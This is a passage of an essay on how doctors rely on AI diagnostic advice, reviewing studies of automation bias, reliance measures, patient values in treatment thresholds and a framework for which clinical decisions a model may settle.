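In one of two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors failed to notice that a new drug did nothing. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. The researchers told the doctors that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

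The patients' classification had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Drug helps everyone equally | Drug does nothing |
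|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The label affected both which evidence the doctors collected and how they read it. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left too few untreated to show how many would have recovered anyway. Many "low sensitivity" patients went without a drug that would have helped them as much as it helped the "high sensitivity" patients.

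Only the gap between the two ratings in the table, about 18 points in the first experiment and 20 in the second, can be attributed to the model's labels. People often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover without it, and Vinas and colleagues had no group of doctors who worked without labels. A human adviser might have produced the same gap. In work by Gaube and colleagues that the sycophancy article cites, wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist.

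Following the labels may also have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had classified the patients, and they may have assumed that somebody had validated it. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. One of Rosenbacke's doctors, who had seen few children with ear problems, preferred to follow the algorithm "instead of making wild guesses". Vinas and colleagues accept that such deference could explain whom the doctors treated. It explains the ratings less well, because by then each doctor had seen 60 outcomes and only had to report what they showed. In the first experiment, which also measured attitudes to AI, the doctors' opinion of AI made no significant difference to whom they treated, so general scepticism gave little protection against the labels' influence.

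### Doctors who had studied AI's mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of how far training protects doctors from being misled by a model's errors. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

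According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, NEJM Clinician reports. Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from then marked the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

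Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

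The trial shows that these doctors could still be misled by a model's errors after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors given partly wrong model output did worse than they would have done alone.

An earlier trial by Qazi's group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include such a group. The researchers trained 60 doctors in Pakistan to use language models, then randomly gave half of them access to one in addition to conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Both groups took about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

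Even the doctors whom the researchers deliberately misled in the later trial scored well above the unaided doctors in the earlier one. This comparison is unsafe because the doctors and cases may have differed, but it suggests that a doctor without specialist help could do worse with no model than with one that is sometimes wrong. Neither trial supports the idea that doctors reliably accept a model's good advice and reject the bad, and the earlier one suggests that they also reject some of the good. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial, which tested whether a behavioural nudge could reduce automation bias among 72 doctors with AI training.

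### When to follow and when to hold out

A model's advice can lead a clinician to correct a wrong answer or to abandon a right one. A framework by Schemmer and colleagues has a measure for each situation. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the clinician adopts the model's answer, out of those where the clinician was first wrong and the model right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the clinician keeps the right answer, out of those where the clinician was first right and the model wrong. Ideally, both are 100%. A clinician who always defers to the model has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who never defers has the reverse.

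In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to CORA, a language-model system that searches dermatology texts and shows the passages behind its answer. They recruited 46 doctors working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, the doctor saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. This gave 736 decisions.

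The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The doctors' first answers were wrong 215 times. CORA was right in 171 of those cases, and the doctors switched to its answer in 110, so RAIR was 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%. CORA was also wrong in the other 44 cases, and we can infer from the counts that no doctor then found the right answer. The doctors' first answers were right 521 times. CORA was wrong in 48 of those cases, and the doctors kept their own answer in 31, so RSR was 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%.

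The doctors gave up 23 right answers, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the doctor's right answer and the doctor changed it anyway. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* has a larger example. After seeing a model's output, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones, but the model had agreed with the right diagnosis in 33 of those 46. Blaming bad advice for every lost answer would overstate the harm that bad advice does.

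The cited passages made a large difference to whom the doctors believed.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, doctors who had the right answer kept it 92% of the time if none of its citations seemed to support it, but only 34.8% of the time if one did. Chanda and colleagues think the doctors often failed to notice when a cited passage was about the right disease and drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question. Citations should help doctors check an answer, but these doctors may have relied on them instead of checking.

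The 34.8% figure is based on only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. They asked doctors to rate the cited passage after showing them CORA's answer, so a doctor already persuaded by the answer may have rated the passage more generously. The change of mind would then partly explain the rating. An experiment that varied the citations and the correctness of the answers separately could settle this.

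The doctors also had good reason to trust supportive citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others. When a doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases with a seemingly supportive citation, so switching was more likely to give the right answer. CORA was also right in 50 of the 75 cases without one, yet the doctors mostly kept their own answers. By doing so, they kept 23 right answers and missed 33 that CORA had given. If every doctor had copied CORA, 644 of the 736 answers would have been right instead of 608.

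Copying the model is a worse policy for a doctor who is more accurate than it is. In the melanoma experiment by Wies and colleagues, the 15 doctors whose own accuracy at least matched the model's gave 26 wrong answers out of 205 without its advice and 38 with it. Some of this rise is probably chance, because people picked for an unusually good first round tend to do less well in the next. Senior doctors seem to defer less. In the ear study, professors accepted the model's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents. But experience gives only partial protection. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions made even the most experienced readers less accurate.

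### From planted errors to the clinic

Researchers plant errors in a model's advice so they can be confident about what caused any change in doctors' performance. Qazi and colleagues chose at random which doctors saw flawed advice, so the flaws are the best explanation for those doctors' lower scores. They could not do this to real patients, and a study that relied on a good model's natural mistakes would have to be very large.

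Studies that plant errors in a model's advice use unrealistically high error rates. Half the recommendations in Qazi's misled group contained an error, and Rosenbacke's model was wrong 40% of the time. The error rate strongly affects the balance of benefit and harm, even if doctors behave in exactly the same way. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 700 of 1,000 cases, makes mistakes independently of the model, and relies on it as the CORA group did, with a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the doctor gains about 116 right answers and loses about 99. With one that is right 98% of the time, the doctor gains about 189 and loses five.

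A doctor who has seen a model succeed for months will probably check it less, so the real RSR may be lower than in an experiment where mistakes are frequent enough to make doctors suspicious. Even a doctor who accepted every answer from the better model would lose only 14 right answers and gain 294. That is a strong argument for using the model, but the 14 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly alone would get a wrong diagnosis, and the count gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed rash.

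Studies that use a model's own mistakes avoid the problem of planting errors, but they have to separate influence from coincidence, because doctors can make the same mistake as a model without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate the model's influence. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations.

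When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the doctor could see it and in 19 of 47 where it was hidden. Much of the apparent deference may therefore be ordinary error, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant visible, against 62.3% without it. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a surgery. One of the paper's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

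Even a spoken simulation leaves out much of what could make a doctor think again. In a hospital, the doctor can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and knows that a mistake could kill someone. The doctor may also be tired, have six other patients waiting, and never learn how the case turned out, whereas the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every result at once. Some of these differences make a doctor more likely to reconsider and others less likely, and the vignette studies cannot show which effect is stronger. The woman with the slow pulse would at least meet an anaesthetist before any operation. The anaesthetist might ask what she remembers of the fall, but is less likely to do so after reading the same summary.

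## Choosing which decisions a model may settle

If a model makes fewer mistakes than the clinician who reviews its answers, the review can harm patients. When the clinician overrules the model, the patient gains if only the clinician is right and loses if only the model is right. In the CORA experiment in dermatology, the doctors would have given 36 more correct answers across 736 decisions if they had always followed the model.

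A loss of that size would matter a great deal across a health system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. A model that prevented one in twenty of those injuries would spare almost 40,000 people a year, and a rule that let clinicians undo half of that benefit would harm about 20,000 of them. Nobody could identify those people, so the rule would attract less blame than a model that harmed far fewer people whose names were known.

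### From formulas to language models

The case for deferring to a calculation is older than AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas that combined a few facts in a fixed way. He found about 20 studies, on questions such as who would succeed in training or commit another crime, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The two were about equally accurate in many studies, and the experts were clearly better in only a few.

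Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, anyone who knows he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore it. But experts who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many, and most of the special circumstances they notice turn out not to matter.

Meehl compared experts with formulas, whereas hospitals now mostly combine the two. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early trial of the combination, in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with instructions refined by the researchers,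 scored 92%. In late 2023, when the trial took place, more than half of the doctors used such models less than once a month or had hardly tried them, so the trial is a poor guide to what doctors and models can do together now.

Nevertheless, in the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians still did worse than many models working alone, even though AI helped them. Each of the 101 physicians wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for these cases by how much each would help or harm the patient. Some physicians did not use the AI available to them.

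Wu and colleagues also calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested in their chats. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice as the physicians had drawn it out. This shows that the physicians had thought of useful things that were missing from GPT-5.4's answers, but lost much of the benefit by leaving out some of its suggestions. Physicians might therefore do more good by adding to a model's plan than by cutting it down. However, no physician actually worked this way, and the calculation does not show that the combination would beat the best model working alone from the full case.

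When a model's answer needs checking, another model can do it. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's plans, and a reviewer from a different developer improved the plans by 2.6 percentage points more on average than a model reviewing its own work. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. They also calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst of the main models they tested. For a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, doing nothing may be the realistic alternative.

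Cancer specialists show a similar pattern. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians from 98 institutions to plan treatment for difficult lung cancers. The plans earned points for meeting requirements that senior specialists had set. The physicians averaged 53 out of 100 unaided, 61 with a search tool and 66 with the AI system. The system alone scored 19 points higher than the physicians who used it. Several of the paper's authors work for Medlinker, which developed the system.

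All three studies used written cases, so somebody had already talked to the patient, examined her and decided what to write down. The studies also marked the answers against experts' judgements rather than patients' outcomes. They support deferring to a model once the relevant facts are written down and people agree on what counts as a good answer, and both conditions hold for part of medicine.

### Why a prediction does not settle a choice

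In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treating it makes sense. Call the probability that the patient needs treatment *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who needs it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The benefit is larger whenever

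*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold. A model can estimate *p*, and trials can measure the treatment's effects. But how bad the harm is compared with the benefit depends partly on what matters to the patient.

Two hypothetical patients have each had surgery for colon cancer, and an accurate model puts each one's risk of recurrence without chemotherapy at 18%. Chemotherapy can cause lasting numbness in the hands. The first patient, a teacher with two small children, considers the benefit of needed chemotherapy nine times as important as the harm of needless chemotherapy. Her risk threshold for treatment is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so she should have it. The second, a pianist, considers the benefit only three times as important as the harm. His threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%, so he should not.

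Counting patients gives the same result. Among 100 people with this risk, 18 need chemotherapy and 82 do not. Treating them all brings 18 × 9 = 162 units of benefit and 82 of harm by the teacher's weights. The harm is the same by the pianist's weights, but the benefit is only 18 × 3 = 54 units.

A more accurate model would not remove this difference. It might move the estimate from 18% to 20%, and the two patients would still choose differently. If the risk were 4%, neither should have chemotherapy, and if it were 40%, both should. Patients' values therefore matter most when the probability falls within the range of thresholds that reasonable people hold. A model that recommends chemotherapy has applied a threshold for the patient, even if its developers never chose one.

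The formula simplifies a great deal by assuming that a patient either needs the treatment or does not, that there is only one treatment to consider, and that she can express her feelings about it as a ratio, which few people can do without help. But a clinician can still use it roughly, by asking whether the decision would change only if this patient felt very differently about the side effects.

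Some tests of accuracy leave this question out. Wu and colleagues give two models' answers to an example case, in which a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wants to continue it. The stronger answer cancels the next dose and allows another attempt only where intensive care is available. The weaker one cites her wishes and lack of alternatives, and proposes a slower infusion with close monitoring. The specialists who rated the answers may well be right that this is too dangerous. But the researchers had told them to rate only medical harm, so the scores do not measure how much risk a dying woman could reasonably accept.

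### Telling the model what the patient wants

Someone who favours deferring to the model can accept the formula and give the model the patient's values as well as her test results. The model could then apply her threshold, perhaps more consistently than a tired doctor would.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which four families of language models all changed their recommendations when the prompt included a patient's preferences. But the models often mentioned the preferences in their written reasoning without changing the recommendation proportionately. A doctor who read the reasoning could easily believe that the model had taken the patient's wishes fully into account. The models also had different starting points. GPT-5.2's recommendations were a full point more aggressive for a heart patient than for a cancer patient, although the heart case may simply have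 called for more treatment.

Developers can probably correct much of this, and newer models may already do better, so an objection based on how poorly models now handle values would not last long. Finding out what a patient values is harder. The pianist may not know how much he fears numbness until someone explains what it would do to his playing. A model might hold that conversation too, but he would still need to recognise the result as his own view and be able to withdraw it.

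A model may work out what follows from a patient's values once she has settled and confirmed them. Gerdes (2025) argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that letting a model rank treatment options in advance need not undermine a patient's autonomy, since it can spare her from sorting through too many at once. Gerdes also warns against letting risk categories drive the decision. A ranking made before anyone has asked the patient what she wants comes close to doing that, because it puts one option first on some basis other than her values.

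### What clinicians know that the model does not

Besides accuracy and values, a third possible reason for human review is that the clinician may have relevant information that the model lacks, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. How much weight this reason deserves depends on how often clinicians who depart from a model do so because of such information.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated it again. Some learned that the result came from a urine dipstick, which they used every day, and others that it came from an AI tool. The researchers made the two equally accurate and told the doctors how accurate they were. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to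 the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. After a negative result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics if it came from the AI than if it came from the dipstick.

Extra knowledge about the patients cannot explain the difference, because both groups read the same cases and had no patients to examine. The doctors said they did not understand how the tool worked, which is a fair reason to be cautious about a new product but does not help identify the patients for whom it is wrong. Huang and colleagues also point out that a doctor in real practice may have information the AI lacks, so departing from its advice is not necessarily an error. Their experiment excluded that information by design, so it shows that distrust alone can lead doctors to depart from the advice, but it does not show that departures in real practice are worthless.

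Cancer care offers contrary evidence. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet as a tumour board to agree on a patient's treatment. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed comparisons between boards and AI systems and found that the two agreed in 62% to 76% of cases. In several studies, the AI's advice followed the guidelines, but boards overruled it because of the patient's other illnesses, earlier side effects or wishes, which the model had no information about.

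One missing fact can account for most of the disagreement between a model and clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) describes a study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. The model agreed with the multidisciplinary board in 20 cases. After the researchers added whether surgeons might be able to remove the tumours, it agreed in 28. The board had already known this decisive fact in those cases, and the model could use it too once someone had written it down. A hospital that records why its clinicians depart from a model can therefore use the reasons to improve the model's input. The remaining departures will increasingly concern things that are hard to write down.

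Agreement with a board does not prove that a recommendation is correct. *The imitation game* compared language models with 21 boards that had each considered the same five cases of sarcoma, a rare cancer of soft tissue. The boards' own recommendations differed widely. A published guideline offers a partial check. In another study that Nikitaras and colleagues describe, the board followed the German guideline in 94.1% of the pre-treatment cases where its decision differed substantially from ChatGPT-4's. The board was probably right in most of those cases, although a guideline can be wrong for a particular patient and the model is now old.

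To measure directly what overrides contribute, a hospital would have to record each override and the reason for it, and follow the patients, including those whose clinicians accepted the model's advice. None of these studies did that. For now, a clinician who can name a fact the model lacked has a much better case for overriding it than one who has only a general doubt.

### Models that recommend more treatment than the board

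When models and tumour boards disagree, the models often recommend more treatment. *Stage II colon cancer* (Birsin, Jeral and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-5 with a tumour board on 179 patients who had undergone surgery for the kind of cancer the teacher and the pianist might have. The options were to watch and wait, to give a single type of drug, or to add oxaliplatin, a stronger drug that can cause the numbness the pianist fears. ChatGPT-5 and the board chose the same option in 70.4% of cases and agreed on whether to give any chemotherapy in 91.1%, so roughly 37 of the 53 disagreements were about how strong the chemotherapy should be. The disagreements arose mostly because ChatGPT-5 recommended more treatment than the board. Agreement was lower for patients aged 70 or over and for those in poor general health.

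In other comparisons, models also tended to recommend more care than clinicians did, with some exceptions. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* reports that all the model families it covers tended to propose more aggressive treatment and extra steps. For example, when one board advised radiation after surgery, the models suggested a new scan first and then possibly another operation. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared how older models and physicians judged the urgency of patients' needs, and most of the models escalated care unnecessarily more often than the physicians did. One model made fewer unnecessary escalations than several others but caused substantially more harm in some versions of the cases, so simply making a model more restrained might cause it to miss patients who need help. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board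 Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one of two models was more cautious than the board.

The study of gynaecological cancers that Liu and colleagues cite as further evidence of aggressive advice does not support that point. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with a board in Athens on 599 patients and counted how often they differed, not which of them recommended more treatment. They differed on surgery in 10.5% of cases. The odds of a disagreement about treatment were nearly three times as high when the cancer had come back. The researchers had instructed the model to follow European guidelines strictly and had not told it what the patients wanted.

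More treatment is not always worse. Boards may undertreat older people because of their age, and a model that recommends chemotherapy for a fit woman of 78 may be correcting that prejudice. Still, we would expect this pattern if models applied a lower treatment threshold than boards do. A hospital that let such a model settle treatment would lower the threshold for everyone, including the pianist, and should at least know that it was doing so.

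### Delegating part of breast screening

A Swedish trial tested a more limited kind of delegation. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which included about 106,000 women. For half of them, software scored the mammograms for risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The other half had the usual two readers.

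| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept at most a 20% rise in cancers appearing between screenings. They observed a 12% fall, and the 95% confidence interval, from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, was within their limit. Requiring two human readers for every woman would have used more of the radiologists' time and found fewer cancers.

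The model settled only whether a second radiologist would read a scan. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that software could read them alone. It also does not show that the women will live longer. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, if at all. Finding them early may save some women's lives but lead others to have treatment they did not need.

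Even so, this is a good decision to delegate. Women who attend screening generally want radiologists to find any cancer, and hardly anyone has a personal preference about how many radiologists look. Their values matter more in deciding whether to attend and what to do if a radiologist finds something, and both of those choices remain open to them.

### A procedure for sorting decisions

A hospital should first break the decision into parts and specify what the model would settle, for example "using a score to decide who gets a second reader" rather than "using AI in breast screening", which is too vague to assess. The hospital can then examine each part in four respects.

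A hospital should start by comparing the accuracy of the model alone with that of clinicians using the model, on patients like its own. If clinicians using the model do better, they should stay involved, but if the model alone does better, the hospital needs a reason other than accuracy to have a clinician review each case. It should not rely on a developer's figures. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The comparison also depends on how clinicians receive the advice, so a hospital that changes its workflow should measure again.

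Staff can also judge how much a decision depends on values by asking whether two well-informed patients with identical test results might reasonably choose differently. The treatment threshold gives a rough check. If the model's probability is above or below almost every patient's threshold, the model can indicate the usual course, and the patient can still refuse. If patients' thresholds fall on both sides of it, someone has to talk with the patient before anyone recommends anything.

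Mistakes do less harm when they can be reversed, so a model may settle more when somebody will discover an error in time to correct it. It may settle more about an antibiotic, which a doctor can stop when the laboratory result arrives two to four days later, than about an amputation, which is permanent. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as it does in sepsis, and the time taken by human review is then a risk too.

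Finally, the hospital should list what the record omits. Staff can review past cases in which clinicians departed from the model or a guideline, and note which facts led them to do so. Staff can add some of these facts, such as whether a tumour is removable, to the model's input. Clinicians can learn others only by examining the patient or listening to her, and a decision that often depends on such facts needs a person who has done so.

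An inaccurate model should not settle any decision, even if staff could easily reverse its mistakes. An accurate model may settle a decision that depends little on values, if staff can correct errors in time and the record contains the relevant information. When all these conditions hold, the hospital needs to justify routine human review as much as it would need to justify leaving it out. It might instead have clinicians check a random sample of cases and give patients a way to ask for a person. If the model is accurate but only some of the other conditions hold, it may settle part of the decision.

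Applied to four decisions, the procedure gives four different answers.

| Decision | Measured accuracy | Dependence on values | Reversibility | What the record omits | What the model may settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this mammogram need a second reader? | Strong evidence from a large trial | Very low | Moderate: later screening or symptoms may reveal a missed cancer | Little, apart from symptoms such as a lump | Whether a second radiologist reads it |
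| Should this person with diabetes see an eye specialist? | Good, but the system misses about one in eight cases | Low | High if screening is regular | New changes in sight | The referral, unless the patient has symptoms |
| Should this patient have chemotherapy after colon surgery? | Varies; models tend to recommend more than boards | High when the risk is in the middle range | Low: some side effects last | Hopes, fears, work, true fitness | The estimate of risk, if validated |
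| Should this frail woman have hip surgery? | Fair for ranking patients by risk of death | Very high | Very low, whichever she chooses | Her wishes, and perhaps why she fell | Nothing beyond the risk estimate |

The eye system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Sánchez reports a trial with 900 people in which it detected 87.2% of those who had the condition and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not, without a specialist checking its results. A mistaken referral takes up a patient's afternoon. If the system misses someone, the next screening may find the disease, so safety depends on how well the hospital calls people back. Where the alternative is a long wait for a specialist or no screening at all, requiring a doctor to confirm each result could lead to people losing their sight.

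For chemotherapy, a well-tested model may supply the 18% risk estimate, and the oncologist should not change it without a definite reason. The oncologist then needs to talk with the teacher and with the pianist about what that risk means for each of them. If a patient's risk were 4%, that conversation could be short.

The case of the 84-year-old woman with the broken hip is different because the model's input lacks much of what matters. The Dutch model's estimate of her risk of death is useful, and a surgeon's guess would probably be worse. But the estimate does not take into account her repeated refusals to go back to hospital, and her record gives the wrong reason for her fall. The decision also cannot wait long, because delay leaves her in pain and may make an operation more dangerous. The hospital should therefore let the model calculate her risk while a doctor asks her at her bedside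 what she remembers of the fall and finds out whether she still means what she told the nursing home.

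## Setting the order and form of the model's advice

The doctor read in the model's summary that the 84-year-old woman had tripped over a rug, and went to her bedside with that explanation in mind. If the doctor had talked with her first, the woman might have mentioned blacking out, and the mistake in the same summary would have been easy to spot. It is often easier for hospitals to change when clinicians see a model's output, and in what form, than to change the model.

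There are four main arrangements, and a hospital can combine them.

| Arrangement | Steps | What it mainly protects | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers first | The clinician reads the output, considers the case and decides | The patient, if the clinician would have missed something | Usually the least |
| The clinician answers first | The clinician records a view, sees the output, then keeps or revises the view | The clinician's own reasoning | Writing the first view and going over the case again |
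| The model stays silent unless it detects a likely error | The clinician works as usual while the model checks the record, and an alert appears only if something looks wrong | The clinician's attention, and the patient from slips | Almost none until an alert appears |
| The model questions the clinician | The clinician proposes a plan, the model raises questions or objections, and the clinician answers them | The patient, from a plan nobody has challenged | Reading and answering each objection |

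### Who answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases from Goh and colleagues' GPT-4 trial. Of these, 27 saw a customised GPT-4's answer before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It gave its own diagnoses, set them beside the doctor's and criticised each one. The doctor could then revise their answers.

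| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Doctors in the second group scored 75% before they saw the model's answer. Doctors scored higher than this under both arrangements, but no higher than the model alone, which had a median score of about 90%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. But on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also took an average of 631 seconds per case, against 688 for those who answered first. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the average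 for those who answered first rose to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than for those who saw the model's answer first.

These results favour letting the model answer first, at least for written cases and a good model. They provide less evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a view of their own. The researchers planted no errors, and the model made few. After the doctors in the second group saw its answer, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

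The model's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. Its instructions told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it had access to both. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 14 times. In 29 matching cases where the model had not seen any doctor's answers, this happened only once. The second opinion therefore partly repeated the first, which risks false confirmation. This may also explain why the doctors who answered first gained less.

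A hospital can keep the model from echoing the clinician by running it on the case before the clinician enters a view, and hiding its answer until then. Neither answer can then influence the other, and the clinician loses no time. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used a similar design, with AI suggestions in a fixed form. Clinicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of answers with the suggestions and 37.2% without them, and clinicians rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, however, so they missed much of the possible gain. Clinicians may resist good advice as well as bad once they have written down a view.

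Seeing the model's work first does not always change what doctors do. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish doctors' notes from chatbot-assisted consultations from those written without the chatbot. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but comparing whole sets of notes could miss a few cases in which it misled them.

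The clinician should therefore answer first when a few minutes are available and the clinician can gather information the model lacks, as at the bedside of a woman who has fallen. The model can go first when speed matters most or the clinician has nothing to add.

### Staying silent until something looks wrong

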